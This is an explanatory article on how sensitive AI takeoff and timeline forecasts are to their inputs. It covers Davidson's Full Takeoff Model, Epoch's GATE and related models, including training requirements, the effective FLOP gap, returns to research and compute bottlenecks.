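# Parameter sensitivity in Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch's AI forecasting models

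## How Davidson's model works and which inputs matter most in it

AI forecasting models calculate dates, durations and growth rates from uncertain inputs, such as the amount of computation needed to train a human-level system. Parameter sensitivity is how much those results change when someone changes an input. It matters a great deal here because nobody can yet measure the main inputs directly, and informed people choose values that differ by factors of thousands or more. Three such models have online versions in which anyone can try other values. Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, when he worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The research group Epoch AI built the other two, the Direct Approach (2023) and GATE (2025).

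In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) examines how suddenly human-level AI might arrive. He defines takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could automate 100%, so a smaller number means a faster takeoff.

In Davidson's question, a cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that happens in the brain. This includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical turning of the wrench. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, meaning what people earned while doing it. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary workflow changes and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task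 now. Davidson is therefore estimating when AI could do these tasks, and he expects its actual effect on the economy to come more slowly in most cases.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting line is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might take AI past 5%, while by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Half of the world economy of about $100 trillion goes to pay for labour, so at 20% AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Reaching the finishing line requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) and enough chips to run it at scale. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

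### Measuring the distance

Davidson measures the distance between those lines in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it uses. Because the numbers are so large, he counts in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. To account for better algorithms, he uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to 2020. If the algorithms of 2025 were ten times as efficient as those of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 would count as ten.

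Two estimates then determine the course of takeoff. The training requirement is the effective compute it takes to train AGI, and Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of that requirement to the effective compute it takes to train a weaker system that can readily perform only 20% of the tasks. His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. On his best guesses, AI would reach the 20% mark at 10³² effective FLOP. Both estimates rest on the premise that some finite amount of compute would have been enough to produce AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only lower that amount. Davidson took this premise from Ajeya Cotra's earlier "Bio Anchors" forecast, which estimated training requirements partly by analogy with brains and evolution.

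### One step of the simulation

Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the experiments, and built a website around the model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the site, whose main feature is a playground where users enter their own input values and see the resulting graphs and tables. Users can also run the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, on their own spreadsheet.

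Each time step starts with a multiplication:

largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software means the efficiency of the algorithms, and FLOP per dollar measures the quality of the chips. The product is effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. Davidson sets the amounts of effective compute at which AI can do 20% and 100% of tasks, and he interpolates between them, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft report. The simulation also checks whether there is enough compute to run all the AI workers, though a shortage seldom holds automation back.

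Automation then speeds up the processes that produced it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes the core of the simulation as three production functions (formulas that calculate output from inputs): one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each depends on capital, human labour, effective compute and the level of automation. Higher output of goods and services provides more money for chips, while more research improves chips and algorithms. All the factors in the multiplication have now grown, so the next step begins with a larger training run and more automation. Human and AI contributions to research also multiply, so if people double the inputs to hardware research and AI doubles them again, the total rises fourfold.

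Investment in the model speeds up at a point Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. When he wrote, the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, and he believed that systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions to output. He expected investment to rise sharply once investors and governments understood this. At wake-up, annual growth in the labour and capital used for hardware research rises from about 4% to about 17%, and growth in software research labour rises from about 20% to 25%. The most abrupt change is in the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run, which triples every year until it reaches a cap. Spending on the run can then grow only as fast as the world's spending on chips, which doubles about every three years. Davidson calls these rules "hacky" because the simulation doesn't model investors' incentives.

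### From eight years to three

Takeoff time is roughly distance divided by speed, so one can make a first estimate by hand. The *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full-length treatment, has a worked example with a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30% a year, chip quality at 40% and software at 40%. These rates are continuously compounded, so they add up. The largest training run therefore grows at 110% a year and crosses the gap in about 13 years.

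Davidson begins his actual estimate with a similar toy model, which leaves out AI's own contribution, as though developers built AI only for demonstrations. In this model, the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year after wake-up while its share of the world's chips is rising, then by about 0.4. At an average of 0.5, a gap of four OOMs takes eight years. That average now looks low, because Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later modelling study, puts recent growth in effective training compute at about tenfold, or one OOM, a year. At that pace, the same gap would take four years.

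Without AI automation, the full simulation gives a takeoff of about 12 years. This is longer than in the toy model because the simulation includes more obstacles. For instance, better chip designs take time to reach production, and researchers who work on the same problem at once make each other less productive. Adding AI automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast and brings Davidson's best guess down to about five years, so automation changes the result more than any other step in the build-up. The evidence behind that step is thin, and Davidson describes his figure for how far scarce equipment would limit AI's contribution as a "wild guess".

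His headline figure is lower still, at about three years. It comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their assumed ranges.

### The baseline Monte Carlo analysis

The analysis consists of 10,000 simulations. For most inputs, Davidson supplied a best guess, a "conservative" value that tends to slow takeoff, and an "aggressive" value that tends to speed it up. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. The training requirement instead comes from Cotra's distribution, which Davidson shifted up by one order of magnitude because AGI is a harder target than the one she had in mind.

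Davidson assumed that some of the inputs are correlated. He used a strong correlation between the growth rates of investment, because if spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research probably will too. He used a moderate correlation between the training requirement and the FLOP gap, reasoning that if AGI takes a very large amount of compute to train, AI that can do the first fifth of tasks may well take far less. He also linked a low training requirement to faster growth in investment, which would start from a lower base. Davidson thinks he overestimated these correlations, and that this made the extreme results more extreme.

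The program also rejects draws which imply that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development (R&D), which Davidson took to be false. It keeps the training requirement from each rejected draw and redraws everything else. Few of the resulting draws combine an easily trained AGI with a wide gap, so the median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3. The narrower gap alone shortens the median takeoff from five years to about four. The other year of the reduction comes from draws in which AI can automate hardware and software research more easily than other work.

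Takeoff lasts 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs. The median is 2.9 years and the 90th percentile is 12.5, although one passage of Davidson's summary gives about 11. These percentiles cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100, which is 89% of them according to the project's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*. A long tail of slow takeoffs raises the mean to 5.1 years. The median date for wake-up is late 2036, for 20% automation 2038, and for 100% automation 2043. The last two dates are five years apart, well above the median takeoff of 2.9 years, because the run with the median date for 20% automation need not be the run with the median date for 100%. The decimals are unreliable, since *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

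To reach his own view, Davidson adjusted this spread by eye for things the simulation lacks, chiefly delays in putting AI to use and sudden jumps in capability. His median stayed at three years, but he gave a 10% chance to a takeoff shorter than about four months and another 10% to one longer than 20 years.

### The seven most important inputs

A spread of outcomes does not reveal which inputs are responsible for it. For that, Davidson and Epoch ran a one-at-a-time test. They moved one input from its conservative to its aggressive value, held the rest fixed, noted how far the results changed, and repeated this for each input. Davidson concluded that seven inputs matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

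1. The AGI training requirement. If it is low, the gap can't be very wide, and developers still have many spare chips to add to the largest run when takeoff starts.
2. The effective FLOP gap, which is the distance that training runs have to cover during takeoff.
3. The parallelisation penalty in R&D. Doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace of progress, and this input sets how much less.
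4. Returns to software research, or how many doublings of algorithmic efficiency follow from each doubling of cumulative research. The best guess is 1.25.
5. How much more easily AI can automate cognitive tasks in hardware and software research than in the economy at large. With a big enough difference, AI might be doing 40% of research tasks by the time it could do 20% of all tasks.
6. The strength of the bottleneck in research from cognitive tasks that AI cannot yet do.
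7. How far a smaller training run can substitute for a full-sized one if the finished AI gets more time to think.

Davidson's summary ranks the inputs but doesn't give the size of each one's effect, so the gap between first and second could be small or large. The ranking also covers only effects on the length of takeoff. An input can rank low and still have a large effect on when AGI arrives. Adding the seventh and last input to the best-guess case brings AGI about five years closer.

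Some of the model's more conspicuous assumptions are not among the seven, including the 6% wake-up threshold and the growth rates of investment. They may have little influence, or Davidson may have given them narrow ranges. A one-at-a-time ranking cannot separate these explanations, because it depends on both how strongly the result responds to an input and how far the tester moved that input. The range tested for the FLOP gap, for example, runs from about one OOM to about eight. Someone who was sure the gap lay between three and five would get a much smaller effect from the same model, and might rank the inputs differently.

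The other weakness of varying one input at a time is that it misses interactions. The time needed to cross the gap is its size divided by the pace of progress, so a faster pace saves more time when the gap is larger. Suppose some input doubles the pace from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year. This saves one year if the gap is one OOM and eight years if it is eight OOMs, but a test that holds the gap at four OOMs shows only a four-year saving. Holding the other inputs fixed can also produce combinations that make no sense. For example, a training requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP with a gap of four OOMs would put 20% automation at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the largest training run had already passed by July 2022. The Monte Carlo analysis screens out such cases.

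A reviewer of the draft warned in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that results taken with every other input at its default could mislead. The reviewer asked for the effect of each input, and of each pair of inputs, averaged over the possible values of the others. The reviewer also asked for the correlation between each input and the outcome across all the Monte Carlo runs. This is close to global sensitivity analysis, which Inman and Hettinger (2023), in *BSM Sensitivity Analysis and Meta-Modeling Next Steps*, define as dividing up the uncertainty in a model's output among the uncertainties in its inputs. A common tool for it is a pair of numbers called Sobol indices. According to *Sensitivity Analysis*, a page of software documentation, one gives the fraction of the output's variance that comes from an input acting alone, and the other adds in its interactions. A wide difference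 between the two would show where the one-at-a-time ranking goes wrong. Epoch AI describes the one-at-a-time test as a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

Even a thorough analysis of that sort would vary only the inputs, not the formulas. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* doubts the first formula, in which better software multiplies the value of every FLOP by the same amount whatever the size of the run. Published results on the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind current language models, suggest that the gain grows with scale. By the reviewer's calculation, a fixed multiplier would understate the benefit of that one change about 150-fold as runs grow from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP. This is roughly two OOMs, or half of Davidson's best-guess gap.

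## Training requirements and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson's top two inputs, the training requirement and the FLOP gap, determine how much compute training runs need. His best guesses are 10³² FLOP for 20% automation and 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI. The AGI figure means that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI if they had been given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it.

### The evidence for a gap of four OOMs

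Davidson first sets an upper bound on the effective FLOP gap between 20% automation and AGI. When he wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and AI was nowhere near 20% automation. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap must be under 11.5 orders of magnitude. His summary gives 7.5, apparently by mistake. He also judged that a run 300 times larger, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, would still fall short of 20%, which lowers the upper bound to nine.

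Davidson also draws evidence from language models, brains and jobs. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs more. He guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which implies a gap of about five OOMs. Benchmark trends also suggest that language models will solve some tests with about four OOMs less training compute than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

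Evidence from human brain size suggests a smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with roughly five more IQ points. A tenfold increase amounts to about 24 such steps, or 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two OOMs. If he counts only the computation a brain does while learning over a lifetime, the gap falls to one OOM. He calls this extrapolation heroic. One weakness is that AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so a limited system might automate a fifth of the economy long before it resembled a person of any IQ.

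Task length could widen the gap. Suppose developers can automate 20% of work by training AI on pieces that take ten seconds of thought, but the rest requires training on pieces that take a month. A month is about five OOMs longer than ten seconds, and the compute needed for training would rise accordingly. The difficulty of reorganising jobs tends to narrow the gap. If a firm can't easily hand half of someone's job to AI, the AI may have to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it can "readily" do any of it.

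Davidson's estimate of four OOMs is a compromise between these arguments. He finds a gap below two OOMs hard to reconcile with how slowly language models improved with compute, and a gap much above five hard to reconcile with the evidence from brains. None of this evidence measures the share of paid work that AI can do at a given level of compute, so his plausible range runs from one OOM to eight.

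### Crossing the gap without help from AI

The pace in Davidson's toy model averages 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, but it slows sharply once the largest training run's share of the world's chips reaches its cap. In his example, the share can rise tenfold before then, which covers one OOM of the gap. The pace afterward is 0.4 OOMs a year, so the remaining three OOMs of a four-OOM gap take 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years, which he rounds to eight. With a two-OOM gap, only one OOM remains, and the crossing takes two to three years. Halving the gap from four OOMs to two therefore shortens takeoff by about two thirds.

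More room to raise the share would also shorten the crossing. If the share could rise a hundredfold, crossing the four-OOM gap would take about five years. Davidson attributes most of the takeoffs shorter than a year in his Monte Carlo analysis to a small gap combined with plenty of room to raise the share, and to AI having already automated much of AI research when the crossing begins.

### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

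A wider gap makes takeoff slower, but in the simulation it also makes AGI arrive earlier. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP. AI then reaches 20% automation at 10³⁴ FLOP if the gap is two OOMs, and at 10³⁰ FLOP if it is six. Developers reach the lower figure years earlier, and from then on AI speeds up research on chips and software and increases the money available for training. With the two-OOM gap, developers would have to get from 10³⁰ to 10³⁴ FLOP with much less help from AI.

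In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson lists this trade-off among the reasons to care about takeoff speed. A slow takeoff leaves more years for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, but it starts sooner. The trade-off also makes a narrow gap an "aggressive" value for takeoff speed but a conservative one for the date of AGI. He concludes that AGI would probably arrive after 2060 only if the training requirement were high and the gap narrow.

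Part of the effect comes from how the model's code sets the early marks. The two inputs fix only the 20% and 100% marks, and the code calculates the earlier ones from the gap. It puts the 5% mark about 1.36 gaps below the requirement, which is 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP on the best guesses. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks are harder than they had thought, so they raise the requirement to 10³⁹ and leave the 20% mark at 10³². The gap grows to seven OOMs, and the 5% mark falls to 10²⁹·⁵. AI then reaches the 6% level that triggers wake-up about 2.5 years earlier, even though the person has learned nothing new about easy tasks. Under a rule that keeps the early marks in place, the date of wake-up doesn't move, and takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

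The reversal also depends on changing the gap alone, and whatever widens the gap may have other effects. If AI stalls after the first fifth of tasks because firms struggle to fit it into their work, the tasks left to people may also hold up research more. In the playground, widening the gap to seven OOMs, strengthening the research bottleneck and removing the option to replace training with thinking time delays AGI, even with the requirement still at 10³⁶. This example somewhat favors delay, since removing that option alone delays AGI by about five years, but it still shows that a slower takeoff need not mean earlier AGI.

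### Lowering the training requirement

Some forecasters think a training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is far too high, so Davidson reran the Monte Carlo analysis with a distribution centred near 10³¹. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, or about two years earlier for each order of magnitude. The median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

The slow outcomes changed most. The 90th percentile for the date moved from 2100 or later to 2055, while the 10th percentile moved only from 2029.6 to 2027. For tasks in hardware and software research, the median takeoff shortened only from 4.3 years to 3.7.

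A lower training requirement leaves less room for a wide effective FLOP gap, and the program rejects draws that don't fit, as it did in the baseline analysis. The rerun therefore changes both the requirement and the gap, and some of the drop in takeoff time probably comes from narrower gaps.

Davidson also compares three scenarios with Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast, which leaves out AI's contribution to its own progress:

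| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (OOMs) | Bio Anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, an easier target than full automation, and the Full Takeoff Model's dates are still earlier. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and about two to faster growth in spending on training. (He gives the difference in the last row as eight years, although the dates are 12 years apart.)

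Raising the training requirement a millionfold delays AGI by 12 years in Davidson's model. But the effective FLOP gap in the table doubles at the same time, and a wider gap brings AGI closer. With the gap fixed at three orders of magnitude, the delay would be longer, so the table understates how much the AGI date depends on the training requirement.

### Thinking time in place of training

Developers may not need a full-sized training run if they can use more compute to run a smaller model. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson expects developers to have plenty of compute for this. A system that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train might take 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, and on his assumptions the world could run about ten trillion copies by the time someone has trained it.

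Davidson gives an example with a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement. The developer then uses enough compute to run 100 billion AGIs to make the weaker system think longer. The result might still match the work of one billion AGIs.

Davidson thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. At about two years per OOM, as in the rerun, that is consistent with the simulation, where this option brings AGI five years earlier. The maths result may be a favourable case, however, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. On tasks where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad, making 100 attempts may add little.

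### Is compute the right measure of difficulty?

The training requirement makes sense only if more compute would eventually have been enough to reach AGI. In 2023 there was a serious argument that it wouldn't, because language models failed at abstract puzzles, long multiplication, and situations unlike their training data. If they lacked some ability that scale couldn't supply, AGI would require a new idea, and the wait for it couldn't be measured in FLOP. Recent models do well on many of those tests, which has weakened the argument. A narrower version still matters. A hospital or an airline may keep a person in charge because of rare failures, and if the last few failures are the hardest to remove, the effective FLOP gap is wide.

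Data could also limit training. Copyright suits could put books and news archives off limits, text written by AI could degrade later training sets, and many skilled workers have never written down what they know. The simulation has no input for data. Davidson says this omission could make the predicted takeoff too fast or too slow, depending on how quickly developers can get more data, but he notes that the supply of high-quality data isn't doubling every one to three years as other inputs are.

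Other reasons to expect a later date concern the pace of progress:

- Automation may add less to GDP than the simulation implies, leaving less money to reinvest in AI.
- Researchers may duplicate one another's work more than Davidson assumes. A much harsher parallelisation penalty moves the best-guess date from 2040 to 2045, though it adds only about two years under his aggressive settings.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could interrupt the supply of advanced chips, perhaps for 20 months.

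Davidson adjusted the simulated distribution to reflect his own view. He lengthened takeoff by about 30% overall to allow for the time needed to gather data, deploy AI and move displaced workers to other tasks. He expects only short delays within AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulators and no wary customers. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump. He puts the chance of a large jump, in which more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate arrives at once, at about 6%. His median didn't change because these adjustments offset each other.

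A fast takeoff doesn't require such a jump, since progress can be continuous and still very steep. In the playground, changing the training requirement easily moves the date of AGI, but under most settings software progress still accelerates sharply shortly before AGI arrives, so the acceleration is a more robust result than the date. The date is also easier to bias by accident. The simulation has more than 60 adjustable inputs, and a modeller who gets a strange date is likely to revisit them until the date looks reasonable, which may just mean close to what colleagues already believe. Estimates of takeoff length were less exposed to this bias in 2023 because there was less consensus about it.

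### Setting the milestones from benchmarks

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, still has a training requirement, but for a different milestone, the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. Its developers estimate the requirement from benchmark results, which they argue had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. They use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. They extend the trend to the horizon they think an automated coder would need, then calculate how much effective compute that implies.

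METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from a research group that measures AI capabilities, highlights uncertainty about the shape of the time-horizon trend, meaning whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last. Changing this input can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The date also depends heavily on how fast the horizon is doubling now and how long it has to become, with plausible requirements ranging from a few years of work to more than a century. After the automated coder arrives, the most influential input is how quickly AI's judgement about which research to pursue improves with effective compute.

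METR considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the shape of its trend, and offers a model with eight parameters in place of 33. In its formula, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve:

share automated = σ(v × (log effective compute − log E))

Here σ is the logistic function, E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. METR's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 20% to 99% takes roughly 4 to 11 orders of magnitude. This closely resembles Davidson's gap, although it covers only AI research and the curve never quite reaches 100%.

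The size of the gap is thus no better known than it was in 2023, and METR's range is higher than Davidson's. METR's model still has a median date of 2032 for 99% automation because it assumes much faster progress. Software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, which together raise effective compute by more than an order of magnitude a year. In the model's sensitivity test, slower automation and steeper diminishing returns to software research delay the date most.

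### The 2023 assumptions and the compute of 2026

In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures that put OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times the run Davidson started from in 2023.

The GPT-6 Astra run's position on Davidson's scale depends on its effective compute, and so almost entirely on the assumed rate of software progress. Davidson assumed that algorithms for training AGI were doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years. At that rate, six years of progress would make the run equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four OOMs short of his 20% mark. If efficiency had instead grown fivefold every year since 2020, the rate METR assumes for the start of 2026, the run would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, within a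 factor of seven of the mark. The two estimates differ by 3.5 OOMs, nearly as much as the shortfall at Davidson's rate. The higher estimate would also rule out a training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, since the run would have exceeded it and AI can't yet do every cognitive task.

Hardware growth is easier to measure, and it has been faster than Davidson assumed. He expected world spending on chips and the computation bought per dollar each to double about every three years at first after wake-up, for combined growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is 0.5 OOMs a year from chips alone, more than the 0.4 Davidson assumed for chips and software together once the largest run's share of chips stops rising. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the Full Takeoff Model gives a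 median AGI date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

However, there may now be less room to raise the share of the world's AI compute that goes to a single training run. Davidson estimated this room at three to four OOMs when he wrote, and expected it to be one to two by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and running its models for users. A training run that used all of OpenAI's compute would leave at most one OOM of room, and one that used a tenth of it would leave about two. Even if the share couldn't rise, a four-OOM gap would close in about six years, compared with Davidson's eight, if chips grew at the recent rate and software at the rate in his toy model.

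## Returns to research and substitutability, in Davidson's model and in Epoch's GATE

The pace at which developers cross the FLOP gap depends on how fast chips and software improve, and both Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE derive that from research. They draw on a family of growth models that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Epoch's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), writes the equation like this:

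growth rate of efficiency = θ × (research input)^λ × (efficiency)^(−φ)

The equation applies separately to chips and to software. θ is a constant that modellers choose so that the equation matches current growth.

λ is the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 1, doubling the research effort doubles the pace of progress. At 0.5 it adds only about 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work. φ measures how much harder new ideas get to find as the technology improves. At φ = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless research effort rises to make up for it.

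### When progress accelerates

While people do the research, research input grows only as fast as companies hire and spend. Suppose instead that AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to efficiency and the equation becomes:

growth rate = constant × (efficiency)^(λ − φ)

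Each improvement speeds up the next if λ is larger than φ, but progress slows if λ is smaller, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Modellers usually express this as the ratio λ/φ, called the returns to research, with a threshold of 1. The ratio also applies to human research, where each doubling of research input eventually brings λ/φ doublings of efficiency if the input grows steadily.

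These examples assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, the ratio is 1.25, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the one before, and ten doublings take about eight years. Raising φ to 0.5 lowers the ratio to 0.8, and ten doublings take about 14 years. The penalty matters even when the ratio stays at 1.25. With no penalty (λ = 1) and φ = 0.8, ten doublings take less than six years. A heavy penalty also weakens the initial boost from automation, since a research workforce ten times as large speeds up progress only 2.5-fold at λ = 0.4.

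### Davidson's estimates of the returns

Davidson fits his equation to historical data on cumulative spending, which gives a best guess of 1.25 for the returns to software research and about five for hardware. Both figures are above the threshold, and he thinks software progress alone would more likely than not keep accelerating after AGI, until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude.

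The software figure is fragile because it rests on what Davidson calls a "shaky" estimate of spending growth and on his cautious 2.5-year doubling time for algorithms. Most measurements in particular fields gave a doubling time of one to two years, which would put the returns between about 1.6 and 3.1 with the same spending growth.

It also matters whether 1.25 already includes the parallelisation penalty. Davidson's toy model multiplies spending growth by the fitted returns (25% × 1.25 = 31% software growth a year), so the 1.25 already reflects any duplication of work in the historical data. The full simulation has the penalty as a separate input, and applying it to 1.25 without re-estimating the returns counts some of the duplication twice. A penalty exponent of 0.7, for example, would reduce 1.25 to 0.875, below the threshold.

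Using cumulative spending also delays the effect of new investment. Annual spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year after wake-up, but the cumulative total includes decades of earlier spending, so its growth rate takes about eight years to rise from 5% to 10%. Chips therefore improve much more slowly at first than they would if the cumulative total also grew at 17% a year. In that case, FLOP per dollar would grow at 85% a year and double about every ten months.

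### Newer estimates

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold. Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, is a co-author. The paper relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

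Other recent figures are closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5-fold) and research input growth at about 0.85. Their ratio gives returns of about 1.1.

Estimates of the returns to research depend on how algorithmic progress is measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts this progress at threefold a year for pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a large body of data, and at tenfold for the whole development process. Research staff have grown two- to threefold a year. Dividing the exponential growth rate of progress by that of staff gives returns of 1 to 1.6 for pretraining and 2.1 to 3.3 for the whole process. Davidson's later studies at Forethought use pretraining efficiency, the more cautious choice.

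All these ratios may be too high, because compute for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. If some of the progress came from the extra compute, crediting all of it to researchers overstates what additional researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

### How much partial automation adds

AI will probably be able to do some research tasks well before it can do all of them, and the remaining tasks may hold up the rest. The substitution parameter, ρ, sets how strongly. Both models combine tasks with a formula of this kind:

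total output = (average over all tasks of (work done on each task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose AI automates a share x of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the tasks that remain. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1−x) times as much labour. If AI raises output on the automated tasks by the same factor, total output also rises by that factor.

If AI does an unlimited amount of work on its tasks, their terms in the average fall to zero, because ρ is negative. The remaining tasks still limit the total, which rises by a further factor of (1−x)^(1/ρ). Automation therefore multiplies output by a factor between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ). The table gives both limits. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, and GATE's default is −0.65, with a range from −5 to −0.2.

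| Share automated | Lower limit | Upper limit, ρ = −5 | Upper limit, ρ = −0.65 | Upper limit, ρ = −0.5 | Upper limit, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 34 | 64 | 4,096 |

A huge AI workforce adds little at ρ = −5 beyond freeing people for other tasks, but at ρ = −0.2 it could raise output 64-fold with half the tasks still left to people. The evidence for any particular value is indirect. *GATE*'s value of −0.65 is a rough average of the ends of a published range for the whole economy, and that range may be a poor guide to AI research.

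The figures also mean different things in the two models. In GATE, the formula gives total labour, which combines with capital to produce output. At the default settings, a 5.8-fold increase in labour raises output only about 3.1-fold until investment adds more machines and buildings.

Davidson applies the same logic to research, where automation may begin earlier. At ρ = −0.5, automating 40% of research tasks instead of 20% raises the upper limit on research input from 2-fold to 4.6-fold. The parallelisation penalty then reduces the effect on the pace of progress.

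These limits rise as AI automates more tasks. At ρ = −0.5, the upper limit rises eightfold each time the share of tasks left to people halves, whether from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates gains in efficiency, which let AI do more research per unit of compute, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Without capability gains to raise the limit, efficiency gains eventually run into it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

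### Capital and experiments

Some tasks need equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's simulation reserves a fixed share of tasks for capital, so even unlimited AGIs could not raise output indefinitely. His rough guess is that, with no new capital, they could raise GDP about sixfold and hardware research about 100-fold.

In software research, the equipment is the compute that researchers use for experiments. AI could increase the number of researchers much faster than factories could increase the supply of chips. Whether limited compute would then stop progress from accelerating depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments, for example by helping researchers choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

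Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and companies would respond by buying far more compute per employee if the two were good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back the other.

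Their basic version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. Their other version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so it measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

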